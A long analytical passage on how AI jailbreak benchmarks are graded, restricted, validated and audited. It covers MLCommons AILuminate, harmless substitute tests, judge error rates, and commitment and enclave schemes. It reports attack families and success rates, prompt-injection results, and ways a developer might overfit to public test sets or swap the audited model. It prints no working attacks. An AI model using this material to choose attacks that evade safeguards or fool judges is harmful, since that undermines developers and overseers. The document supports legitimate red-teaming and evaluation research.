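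A reporting system needs a way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates each jailbreak from zero to three on four points:

- **Capability gain** is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other models and tools already allow. A three means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards.
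- **Capability scope** is how widely the jailbreak works. A zero means that it works for one action or target only, and a three means that it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.
- **Ease of deployment** is how easily an attacker can use it.
- **Ease of discovery** is how easily someone can find it.

The first two points measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. A jailbreak that helps someone overload a website with traffic may get a zero for capability gain, because criminals already sell that service.

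This score applies the marginal-risk argument, and corpus owners could use it to decide what to restrict and when to lift the restriction. The baseline moves as ordinary models and tools improve, so an attack that deserves restriction in 2026 might score zero in 2028 and be safe to publish. However, the draft is about ranking jailbreaks for repair, and the Forum advises against relying on it before the comment period ends on 21 December. Anthropic has published an early draft of a similar scale, which it is developing with partners.

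### Who may hold what

Owners set most of the rules on access themselves, and public law applies mainly through export controls. An owner who stops giving out a file can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

| Material | Who may hold it | Conditions | What is public | Can the owner withdraw access? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate demo prompts | Anyone | Credit to MLCommons | The prompts | No | Written policy |
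| AILuminate practice prompts | Developers who obtain them from MLCommons | MLCommons licence, with scores for internal use only | The demo sample | Only for new requests | Written policy |
| AILuminate official prompts | MLCommons | Tested systems receive them during the test | Official grades | No outside holders | Written policy |
| Version 0.5 attacks | MLCommons, with private descriptions for owners of tested systems | No public release | Anonymous scores | Not once described | Written policy |
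| Later MLCommons jailbreak files | Qualified auditors and participants | Access controls | Descriptions of mechanisms | Undecided | Proposal |
| MHJ conversations | Researchers who apply | Non-commercial research | Findings and a list of tactics | Only for new requests | Written policy |
| Export-controlled items found in MHJ | Nobody through the dataset | US export regulations | Nothing | Not shared | Law |
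| FORTRESS | Anyone for 500 prompts, Scale AI for the rest | Private prompts kept for the leaderboard | 500 prompts and the rankings | Not for the public half | Practice |

The table also shows that anyone who isn't a developer, an approved researcher or an owner of a tested system can see the scores and a sample of the requests, but hardly any of the attacks.

### The objection that gatekeepers favour insiders

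Whoever controls a restricted corpus decides who can criticise it. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta's research division, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have taken part in its working group. These companies develop the kind of system that AILuminate grades. Even if their employees never see an official prompt, they can help decide which harms count and what an acceptable response looks like. MLCommons also invites members to contribute attacks, and contributors would know those attacks before the test.

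MLCommons' rules on publicity strengthen the objection. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from the demo or practice tests, and allow a system's owner to discuss them only internally. They also forbid comparisons between AILuminate results and those of other benchmarks. A researcher who used the demo prompts to show that a highly graded system gives harmful answers would therefore break the rules by publishing the score. Comparing FAR.AI's findings with an official grade would also break them.

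There is a good reason for part of the ban, since without it a company could train a system on the practice prompts, run the practice test and advertise the result as an AILuminate grade. But MLCommons could prevent that by requiring people to label unofficial results clearly, as it already does for internal use. It is also unclear how the ban fits with the demo prompts' open licence, which lets anyone reuse them with credit. Nor is it clear whether MLCommons could enforce the ban against a critic who never agreed to the guidelines.

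Defenders of restricted tests can reply that membership is open. MLCommons invites others to join the working group, whose members also include universities and civil society groups. Developers know how their systems fail, and they are more likely to use a test they helped to design. None of the 39 text models in version 0.5 got a grade above Good under attack, so the test was probably not designed to make models look good. But because the results are anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether members' models did better than others.

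Open membership also helps only people who have time for the meetings. It differs from independent review, in which someone with no stake in the results examines the restricted material and reports on it. The reviewer needs access to the attacks and the judge's errors, and the freedom to publish an unfavourable conclusion. If the gatekeeper chooses and pays the reviewer, much of the original objection remains.

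Competition between testers reduces the power of any one gatekeeper. FAR.AI assembled its attacks from public techniques, so it did not need anyone else's corpus. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks because most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

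Gray Swan also developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes open-weight models. Attackers who hid instructions in other content compromised one of Nvidia's models 94.3% of the time, the worst result on that test. The collaboration evidently didn't stop Gray Swan from publishing this result, although one case can't show that commercial ties never matter.

Independent testers still need permission to attack other companies' systems. Authorisation protects a named tester within an agreed scope. Li and colleagues, for example, obtained it for their attacks on commercial models. A safe harbour protects anyone who follows published rules, such as testing in good faith, storing outputs safely and reporting serious findings privately. People without contacts at a developer gain more from a safe harbour, because they don't need individual approval.

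*A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because of the risk of account suspensions. A developer could remove that risk by promising not to suspend the accounts of researchers who follow its rules, or sue them. But its promise wouldn't bind other companies or public prosecutors, so protection from criminal charges would have to come from legislation.

A safe harbour would also give an excuse to people who misuse models, since they could claim to be researchers when their accounts trigger an alarm. Developers could ask people to register before testing or to use separate accounts, but registration brings back some of the gatekeeping. A lighter check, such as confirming identity without judging the project's merits, would exclude fewer outsiders.

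Safe harbours let outsiders build their own tests but don't give them access to anyone else's. A researcher with full legal protection could attack every system that MLCommons grades and still not know which tactics produced the official scores.

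## Whether harmless substitutes predict performance on harmful requests

Anyone can run a test built on a harmless substitute, because it needs neither a restricted corpus nor a gatekeeper's approval. But developers want to know how a defence would perform against real misuse. If defence A beats defence B when the forbidden material is harmless, does A also beat B on harmful requests?

People draw three different conclusions from harmless tests:

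- A defence failed on the substitute, so the method behind it is weak in general.
- A defence succeeded on the substitute, so it is safe.
- Defence A did better than defence B on the substitute, so A is also better against real harms.

The argument from failure is the strongest, and the argument from success is the weakest. The argument from rankings matters most to a developer choosing a defence, but there is little direct evidence for or against it.

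### Why a filter may ignore the substitute

A classifier trained on chemical-weapons content is working as intended when it lets through arithmetic or a banned colour word such as "purple". A tester who counts this as a failure learns nothing about how well the classifier blocks chemical-weapons content.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much attacks reduced accuracy on harmless science questions, but tested the attacks against Anthropic's filter with harmful biology prompts. The loss of accuracy was a poor predictor of success against the filter, since most of the attacks failed whether they reduced accuracy a little or a lot.

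Describing the new rule to the filter may not help. According to *BARRED* (2026), a paper on training filters for custom rules, filters with a fixed list of harms can't handle user-defined rules without retraining. Other filters read the rule each time they run, but they need larger models and are less accurate than a filter trained for the task.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, wrote 543 test conversations in which a chatbot follows or breaks its company's rules, such as a ban on giving discounts. They tested existing guards on these conversations and on six safety datasets. Meta's LlamaGuard3 had an F1 score (which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct) of 84.2% on responses from HarmBench. It scored 13.1% on the company rules, even though the team had added rule-breaking to LlamaGuard3's list of unsafe content.

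Part of that drop reflects the difficulty of the harmless test, in which half of the rule sets contain ten or more rules and some require the guard to count or to connect several messages. Even so, anyone who judged LlamaGuard3 by the harmless test alone would think it almost useless.

### Rebuilding the defence around the harmless rule

The remedy is to rebuild the same defence with the harmless rule in place of the real one. Kim and colleagues did this by training models to avoid the word "purple" instead of relying on the models' existing safety training. How much a tester has to rebuild depends on the defence.

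| Defence | What the tester has to replace |
|---|---|
| Filter that rejects improbable text | Nothing, because the filter ignores the subject |
| Standing instruction to the model | The wording of the rule |
| Refusal training | The training examples, followed by new training |
| Classifier with fixed categories | The labelled examples, followed by new training |
| Unlearning | The knowledge that the method removes |

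Such a test evaluates the method rather than the deployed system. A rebuilt classifier has the same design as the original but different training data, a different definition of what to block and perhaps a different threshold for raising an alarm. Testing it won't show, for example, whether the company's own classifier misses harmful requests in a particular language.

A method may also do poorly on a harmless topic because its training set is smaller, since a company may have far more training examples for chemical weapons than a researcher can write for the substitute. A weapons classifier also has to let ordinary chemistry through, but a ban on all mathematics leaves no similarly close topic that must be allowed. A ban on one branch of mathematics, with the others still allowed, would be a closer match.

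EvilMath, the set of school maths problems reworded to sound alarming, avoids the rebuilding because it relies on refusals the model already has. It works only when the model misclassifies a harmless problem as a harmful request, because a model that classified the problem correctly would answer it, leaving no refusal to attack. The approach is therefore least useful for testing the safeguards that classify harm most accurately.

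### What failure and success show

Kim and colleagues argue that if current methods can't enforce a ban on one word, which anyone can define exactly, there is serious doubt that they can enforce a complicated definition of harm. This is a good argument against the claim that a method will reliably enforce whatever rule a developer gives it, because one fair counterexample refutes that claim. Nasr and colleagues' results with harmful requests support the same conclusion, since they also broke defences that rely on training or on altering the prompt. However, they attacked different defences, so the two studies aren't a direct comparison.

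A simple rule may still be hard to enforce, especially when a single word is enough to break it. Safety training may also have taught a model a broad concept of harm that helps it with requests it has never seen, but the model has no comparable reason to avoid mentioning a colour. Mu and colleagues found that chat models with safety training followed harmless rules worse than versions without it, so a model that follows such rules poorly won't necessarily handle harmful requests poorly. Failure on a substitute is a reason to distrust a defence until someone has tested it on harmful requests, but it doesn't show how often the defence would fail on them.

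A defence's success on harmless substitutes is much weaker evidence than its failure. An output filter stops every attack in the Purple Problem because forbidden output is defined exactly, and no such definition exists for real harms. Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning nearly eliminated successful attacks on their harmless tasks, but their automated attacker still needed only a few attempts to get answers to requests from a misuse benchmark. Hoover and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to judge conversations using only harmless company rules. One version scored 75.9% on new rules of that kind but 53.2% on WildGuard, a dataset of harmful and harmless conversations.

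Testing on harmless substitutes is still useful for eliminating weak methods. If a method passes a fair test of this kind, a developer has more reason to pay for an expensive test with real harmful requests.

### When a ranking would carry over

Kim and colleagues' division between defining harm and enforcing the definition helps to explain when a ranking should survive. Suppose a defence's definition misses a share m of the harmful outputs that attackers seek, and its enforcement fails on a share e of those the definition covers. With an exact harmless rule, m is zero and the defence success rate is 1 − e. If enforcement fails equally often on real harms, the success rate there is

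(1 − m)(1 − e).

The following numbers are invented.

| | Enforcement failures, e | Harms the definition misses, m | Success on the substitute | Success on real harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 10% | 40% | 90% | 54% |
| Defence B | 30% | 10% | 70% | 63% |

Defence A does better on the substitute because it enforces its rule better, but it does worse than Defence B on real harms because its definition covers fewer of them. If both used the same definition, m would be the same for both and their ranking couldn't change. A substitute is therefore better suited to comparing two ways of enforcing one definition, such as two training methods that use the same labelled examples, than to comparing finished products from two companies.

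The calculation assumes that e is the same for harmless and harmful material, which may not be true. A model might refuse requests about weapons more reliably than requests about biology homework, and the difference could vary between defences. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between definition and enforcement isn't entirely clear.

A model that refuses nearly everything will do well on both harmless substitutes and harmful requests, so general reluctance can make a substitute look more predictive than it is. When Guo and colleagues left out the training requests that discourage over-refusal, GPT-5-Mini showed slightly higher resistance on mostly harmless rules and scored higher for safety in real sensitive conversations (97.4% instead of 95.7%). But its helpfulness in those conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, so the two safety results may agree at least partly because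 the model had become less willing to answer.

### The closest evidence

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have attacked the same jailbreak defences with both harmless substitutes and real harmful requests and compared how the defences ranked. Several studies cover part of the question.

Nikolić and colleagues forbade a harmless topic in three ways, and some attacks reduced accuracy under all three. This makes it less likely that the loss, called the jailbreak tax, is a side effect of one way of forbidding a topic. The tax differed between attacks under all three methods, but its size also varied between methods. The largest loss was 91% with a system prompt and only 26% on EvilMath. The experiments compared attacks rather than defences. The correct answers were also harmless in every case, so the same loss might not occur with harmful answers.

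There is some evidence that jailbreaks lower performance on harmful requests as well as harmless ones. According to Nikolić and colleagues, the StrongREJECT paper tested jailbreaks on models without safety training and also found that jailbreaks lowered scores on ordinary exam questions. Zhu and colleagues report that, in the same work, many jailbreaks produced poorer answers to harmful requests than a plain request would have, although an automated judge scored those answers. To get firmer results, Nikolić and colleagues want developers to give researchers access to models without safety training, which they would test on harmful tasks that can be scored reliably, for example in cybersecurity.

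Hoover and colleagues come closest to comparing defences. They tested five existing guards, one of them in two modes, on both kinds of material.

| Guard | Average F1 on six safety datasets | F1 on harmless company rules |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5% | 22.0% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 20.9% |
| GuardReasoner-8B without written reasoning | 75.1% | 51.1% |
| NemoGuard | 72.3% | 23.7% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 72.1% | 13.1% |
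| ShieldGemma | 54.0% | 38.2% |

The guards' rankings on the safety datasets and on the harmless company rules have a rank correlation of −0.14, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The harmless results therefore give almost no indication of which guard is best at detecting harm. ShieldGemma ranked last on the safety datasets but second on company rules. Letting GuardReasoner write out its reasoning improved its average on the safety datasets but cut its score on company rules by more than half.

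But with only six rows, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 0.8, which doesn't rule out a strong relationship in either direction. Nobody had rebuilt these guards for the company rules, so the comparison illustrates the problem with unadapted filters but can't show whether rebuilding them solves it.

In the same paper, Hoover and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B on different sets of material and tested every version on both WildGuard and the company rules.

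| Training material | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on company rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety datasets | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| Harmless rules | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Half of each | 77.2% | 66.7% |

Training on harmless rules improved performance on WildGuard about 70% as much as training on safety datasets did. Training on safety datasets, however, produced only about 14% of the possible improvement on company rules. Practising with many different rules evidently helped the model recognise harm more than practising with a fixed set of harms helped it apply new rules.

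This is encouraging for training on harmless material, but less so for using it to choose a method. On the harmless test of company rules, the version trained only on labels scored 75.9%, and the version in the table, which was also trained on written reasoning and with reinforcement learning, scored 75.4%. The second version scored 14.8 points higher on WildGuard, but a developer who looked only at the harmless scores would have had no reason to choose it. Both versions judged fixed conversations, and the team didn't search for new attacks against them, so the results show more about how well they recognise harm than about how well they resist jailbreaks.

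Guo and colleagues also found that training on harmless rules helps with real requests. They gave GPT-5-Mini a written safety policy and tested it on difficult conversations like those in OpenAI's products. After training, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. They suggest that training on harmless conflicts carries over because a harmful request is another case of a user contradicting an instruction with more authority.

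That explanation is plausible, but the improvement varied widely between tests. The model's resistance rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, but from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. The experiment also covers only one training method, so it can't show whether harmless rules would rank several methods correctly.

### Harmful datasets can mislead too

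When a substitute and a harmful dataset give different results, the harmful dataset may be the misleading one. Golchin and Wetter found that widely used harmful datasets rely so heavily on obvious trigger words that they make models look safer than they are. A defence that reacts mainly to such words could rank first on one of these datasets but do badly against someone who words harmful requests carefully. In that case, a substitute that ranked the defence last would better predict how it performs against real misuse.

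Model rankings on harmful requests also depend on whether the test includes an attack. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a broad safety benchmark, adding jailbreaks substantially changed the order of the models. Llama models looked robust on plain requests, but under attack their rates of harmful responses rose at least several-fold, while the rate for Claude models sometimes fell. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treats safety on plain requests and robustness to jailbreaks as related but separate properties.

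Which model appears safer can also depend on the type of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. An automated search for suffixes succeeded on 36% of HarmBench requests to the ordinary model and 67% of those to the safety-trained one. When a second language model rewrote the prompts instead, the order reversed, with success rates of 98% for the ordinary model and 75% for the safety-trained one. Across the nine models that faced both attacks, the rank correlation between the two sets of success rates works out at about 0.71.

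Changing the harmful dataset made much less difference. The models ranked almost identically on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with correlations above 0.98 on measures that account for the compute an attacker needs. This close agreement isn't surprising, because the two datasets are similar in style and share some material. It still gives a standard for judging a harmless substitute, provided that the substitute and the harmful dataset are tested with the same attacks.

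### How to test the substitute itself

A validation study would run several defences through both kinds of test and compare the rankings. It could work as follows:

1. Choose one open-weight model and at least eight defences of different types. Rebuild each around a harmless topic that has permitted neighbours, and build another version for real harms.
2. Attack both versions with the same methods and the same computing budget, adapting the attack to each defence.
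3. Run every prompt several times.
4. Grade the harmless answers with an exact check and have people review a sample of the harmful ones.
5. Send permitted requests to both versions, and report separately any defence that refuses too many of them.
6. Rank the defences on each test and calculate the correlation.

Tests need repeating because the same prompt can produce very different results. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that, for nearly one in five jailbreak prompts, the scores for ten sampled answers ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

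The human review is needed because judges of harmful answers don't all measure the same thing. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language. If the judge makes different errors on different defences, the ranking of defences on harmful requests may be wrong even when the ranking on harmless substitutes is right.

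Suppose the study produced these defence success rates. All the numbers are invented.

| Defence | Harmless topic | Real harms | Rank, harmless | Rank, harmful | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | 92% | 61% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 70% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitor that reads the rule | 68% | 66% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Input classifier | 55% | 38% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
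| Refusal training | 47% | 45% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Example refusals | 30% | 22% | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 27% | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Rejecting improbable text | 12% | 15% | 8 | 8 | 0 |

With n defences and a difference d between each defence's two ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 10) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.88.

The correlation is high, and the same three defences rank in the top three on both tests. But a developer who picked the top defence on the harmless test would choose the output classifier, which is only third best on real harms. Output filters benefit most from a rule that is easy to define, so the study should also report how the rank of each type of defence changes between the two tests.

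With only eight defences, the approximate 95% interval for this result is 0.47 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be much weaker than it looks. Smaller studies are even less certain. Zhu and colleagues, for example, ranked five question sets by how much reasoning they require and by how much jailbreaks reduced accuracy on them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 for three of their models (p = 0.04) and 0.60 for another (p = 0.28). If five items are ordered at random, 5 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.90.

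The laboratory should also test the defences on a second harmful dataset that has no obvious trigger words. If the def
ences' rankings on the two harmful datasets correlate at 0.98, and the ranking on the substitute correlates with each at 0.88, the substitute loses some information. If the two harmful rankings correlate only at 0.85, a correlation of 0.88 for the substitute is about as good as anyone could expect.

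Half of this study requires real harmful requests, so a laboratory with secure storage would have to run it. Other researchers could then test defences of the types it covered using the harmless half alone, but a new type of defence would need another comparison with real requests.

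## Whether outsiders can check results from restricted tests

A laboratory that compared harmless substitutes with real harmful requests would probably publish its rankings and keep the requests private. Other researchers would have to decide how far to trust the rankings. Every test with a private attack corpus has the same problem, because readers see a percentage but not the prompts and responses used to calculate it.

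### Three levels of checking

Outsiders can check a result by rerunning the same items, rebuilding the test from its description, or having a trusted party audit it.

Rerunning the test items can expose invented figures, software faults and scoring mistakes, but not a poor choice of items, because the rerun uses the same set. It also has to use the same version of the system, which only the company can guarantee for a commercial model.

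Outsiders can rebuild a restricted test by writing new prompts that fit its published description. If the new test gives a similar result, the finding probably doesn't depend on the particular prompts. A different result is harder to interpret. When MLCommons implemented published attacks for its own benchmark, it couldn't always reproduce the original success rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* attributes this partly to differences in the models tested and partly to definitions, since one study may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while another requires an answer that achieves the harmful aim. Someone rebuilding a restricted test has even less to work from, because the published description leaves out the attack details.

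An auditor can examine the prompts, responses and scores directly, but everyone else has to trust the auditor. MLCommons keeps the full evidence from version 1.0 for authorised auditors and researchers. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. That review is a useful check for errors, but it isn't independent because the reviewer belongs to MLCommons.

| Type of test | Rerun the same items | Rebuild from the description | Audit by a trusted party |
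|---|---|---|---|
| Published set | Yes, if the system is still available | Yes | Possible, but less necessary |
| Harmless substitute | Yes, if the system is still available | Yes | Possible, but less necessary |
| Partly private set | Public items only | Partly | Needed for the private items |
| Private set | No | Partly | The only direct check |

Anyone can check how a defence performs on a harmless substitute, but they still need access to harmful requests to check whether that result predicts how the defence performs on harmful requests.

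### What a restricted report should disclose

Readers who can't see the test items need enough detail to interpret the percentage and build a similar test. The test's owner can usually provide this detail without giving anyone a working prompt.

| Detail | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Number of items in each hazard category | An overall rate can hide a category with many failures or very few items |
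| Types of attack and the number of prompts for each | A low success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak |
| Attempts per item and the rule for counting a success | More attempts give the attacker more chances |
| Model version, test date and settings | The company may have changed the system since |
| Safeguards switched on | A model without its usual filters may behave differently from the product |
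| Success rate on plain requests | Some harmful answers may not be due to the attack |
| Judge and its measured errors | The judge may miss successes or count harmless answers |
| Uncertainty | A small difference may be due to chance |

The counting rule can greatly change the reported success rate. Besides rates per attempt and per request, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* describes a combined rate, which counts a request as jailbroken if any of several attack variants works on it. If three variants each succeed on a different 10% of requests, their average success rate is 10%, but the combined rate is 30%.

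MLCommons discloses more about version 1.0 of its benchmark than it did about version 0.5. It names the eight open-weight models tested and describes the 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. It also gives success rates for broad types of attack, averaged over the models. Role-play and template attacks succeeded most often, at 35.7%, while several types that disguise or slightly alter the request succeeded 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. As in version 0.5, MLCommons keeps the attacks and the make-up of its judge secret.

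It also withholds each model's results by hazard category until it can give margins of error. With 24 requests in a category, one response to a plain request changes a model's rate by 4.2 percentage points.

The right amount of detail to publish can differ between hazards. MLCommons expects to keep publishing only pooled results for indiscriminate weapons, because the worst possible misuse would be catastrophic. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to publish results for individual models, after child-safety experts advised that organisations responding to such abuse would find them useful.

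### How uncertain a small percentage is

Suppose a restricted test records 12 successes in 400 attempts, a rate of 3.0%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.03 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. The simpler method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works badly for rare events. If none of the 400 attempts succeeded, it would give a range of 0% to 0%, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 1%.

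The formula assumes 400 independent attempts. If the tester instead applied ten attacks to each of 40 requests, the attempts on one request would probably have similar outcomes. With m attempts per request and a correlation of r between their outcomes, the effective number of attempts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If r = 0.2, the 400 attempts give only as much information as about 143 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 1.2% to 7.3%. The MLCommons benchmark also reuses its 24 requests per category with different attacks, so treating every response as independent would overstate the certainty of its results.

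Results can also vary between runs of the whole test. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreak tests, cites earlier work in which chance and trivial changes in procedure had surprisingly large effects on safety results. The owners of a restricted test should therefore disclose how many times they ran it and how much the results varied.

### Comparing public and private results

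The owner of a private test set can check for overfitting by running the same system on that set and a comparable public one. Overfitting means that a developer has improved a system's score on the known items without making it equally resistant to new ones.

| Set | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 12 of 400 | 3.0% | 1.7–5.2% |
| Private | 36 of 400 | 9.0% | 6.6–12.2% |

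The difference is 6 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points. If the attempts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. The developer may have trained on the public prompts, deliberately or by accident.

But the private prompts may be harder, or their attacks may be newer. The owner may also have run the two sets with different settings, or the developer may have changed the system between runs. The judge may make more mistakes on responses to one set.

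MLCommons' two benchmark releases show how much a test's design can affect its results. The average resilience gap, the drop in acceptable responses under attack, was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0. MLCommons warns against treating the smaller gap as evidence of safer models, because it had changed the models, requests, attacks and judge. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 result.

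Dividing one pool of prompts at random into public and private sets, as MLCommons did for AILuminate, makes the two sets equally difficult on average. The owner should then run both sets at the same time with the same settings. If a random division is impossible, the owner could test an older model whose training ended before the public set came out. If that model shows a similar gap in scores, the private set is probably harder. If it does equally well on both sets, overfitting becomes a more likely explanation for the newer model's gap.

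The absence of a gap is only weak evidence against overfitting, because the private prompts may have leaked too.

### Judge errors that depend on the attack

Even an auditor with every prompt can't trust the results if the judge misread the responses. Suppose the judge in the invented example misses 16% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. The true success rate p on the public set then satisfies

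0.84p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.03,

which gives about 1.2%. Roughly eight of the 12 recorded successes would be false alarms.

Now suppose the private set's attacks produce more unusual responses, and the judge wrongly flags 8% of the harmless responses. The 36 recorded successes would then correspond to a true rate of about 1.3%, and the judge's errors would account for almost the whole gap between the sets.

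If a judge is right about 98% of 300 role-play responses but only 66% of 100 encoded ones, its overall accuracy is 90%. A system that often gives harmful answers in code might then look safer than one that gives them in plain language. Nobody had measured such differences in the MLCommons judge, so Maple and colleagues withheld comparative results in February 2026. They expected the next release to measure judge errors separately for each family of attacks.

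Version 1.0 includes comparative results but only one pair of error rates for the judge as a whole. The judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. MLCommons measured its judges against 859 responses labelled by people, none of which came from two attacks that it added later. It excluded a third attack from the results after finding a limitation in the judge. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and largely agreed on the final verdicts, but one person labelled the rest.

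The judge flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack, fewer than false alarms alone would have produced at these error rates. The rates therefore can't hold for the whole run, as was also the case for the plain requests in version 0.5. The labelled responses must differ from those in the full run in some way that affects the judge. MLCommons considers the judge stable enough for relative grades but concedes that its errors may vary between attacks and systems, so small differences between systems are weak evidence that one is safer.

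An attack's measured success rate also depends heavily on the choice of judge. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested automated judges on 596 responses labelled by people. At the measured error rates, a dedicated classifier would report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones, while the most cautious language-model judge would report six or seven. Adding innocent framing around an unchanged harmful response reversed the language-model judges' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. An attack that changes the format of the response might therefore fool the judge as well as the model. Gao recommends testing judges against such changes and publishing their precision (the share of reported successes that are real) and recall (the share of real successes they detect).

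*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six judging methods on two other sets of labelled responses. The best method, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with people 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other. With JailbreakBench's judging instructions, only 64.7% of the responses flagged as successful jailbreaks in the second set really were. That set contained no refusals, which made its responses harder to judge, and the study used a different model from the one JailbreakBench recommends. Each dataset also came from a paper that proposed one of the competing methods, which may have favoured those methods.

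### Publishing a hash before the test

An owner could change a private set after seeing the results, for example by removing prompts on which a favoured system failed. To rule this out, the owner can publish a cryptographic hash of the set in advance. The hash is a commitment, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines as something that reveals nothing about the contents and that its owner can't later open to show different contents.

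1. The owner finalises the prompts and scoring instructions and adds a long random value, so that nobody can confirm guesses about the contents.
2. The owner calculates the hash and publishes it with a date.
3. The owner runs the test and reports the results.
4. An auditor receives the original file and random value, recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

A matching hash proves that the items have not changed since the owner published it, but not that they were well chosen, that the owner used all of them or that the reported scores are correct. The owner could have tried many prompts beforehand and hashed only those that gave the desired result. Until someone trustworthy has seen the file, the public can't confirm that the hash belongs to a real test set.

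The tested model needs a commitment too. Otherwise, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* points out, a company could pass an audit with one model and give its customers another.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, uses this method for 1,200 hidden test items. One published hash fixes the items' parameters, while others fix the software that contains their wording and the grader. A generator produces the items using a secret key, so if they leak, the team can produce a replacement set with a new key. This works well for calculations, because a program can change the numbers and compute the new answer. Replacing jailbreak prompts would be harder, because new wording might make an attack stronger or stop it from working.

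### Letting chance choose what an auditor sees

An owner who shows an auditor only part of a test set might choose the best items. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a protocol called NoCherry that prevents the owner from choosing which items the auditor sees.

The owner hashes every item separately, with a secret random value for each, and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. A network outside the owner's control publishes a new random number every three seconds. The protocol chooses the sample using a number generated after registration. The servers sign receipts, which anyone can use to check that the owner revealed the right items.

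If each item has a probability p of selection, the chance that the sample includes at least one of k bad items is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A 10% random sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one bad item if there are 50 in the corpus, a 65% chance if there are ten, and only a 10% chance if there is one. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find widespread faults but often misses rare ones. Detection also depends on the auditor recognising the bad items in the sample.

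An owner might register several versions of the list and show only the most favourable sample. For a set of 1,000 items with ten bad ones, drawing five samples in secret would raise the chance of getting one with no bad items from 35% to 88%. NoCherry prevents this by allowing only one registration under a name agreed in advance, provided at least one of the required servers is honest.

The method requires little computation. Karamuk and colleagues report that committing to 100,000 items took 200 milliseconds, and that each item added 67 bytes. However, the servers did not always accept registrations in time. In one set of trials, only 39 of 70 registrations succeeded on all three servers, and under the strictest rules a failure on one server fails the audit. The paper sketches its security arguments but does not give full proofs.

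The owner of an attack corpus could show the selected prompts only to an approved auditor. The public receipt would still list the hashes of the prompts the auditor should have seen. But the sample comes only from the registered list, so the auditor couldn't tell from it whether the owner had left important attacks off that list.

### Running the test in attested hardware

A secure enclave can stop a company from reading private prompts that an evaluator sends to its servers, which a hash can't do. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The chip signs a hash of the software running inside, and the evaluator and the company can use this signature, called an attestation, to check the software before they hand over anything secret.

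*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs audit code on a model inside an enclave and publishes a signed record linking the result to hashes of the model, code and dataset. The design also lets customers check later that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

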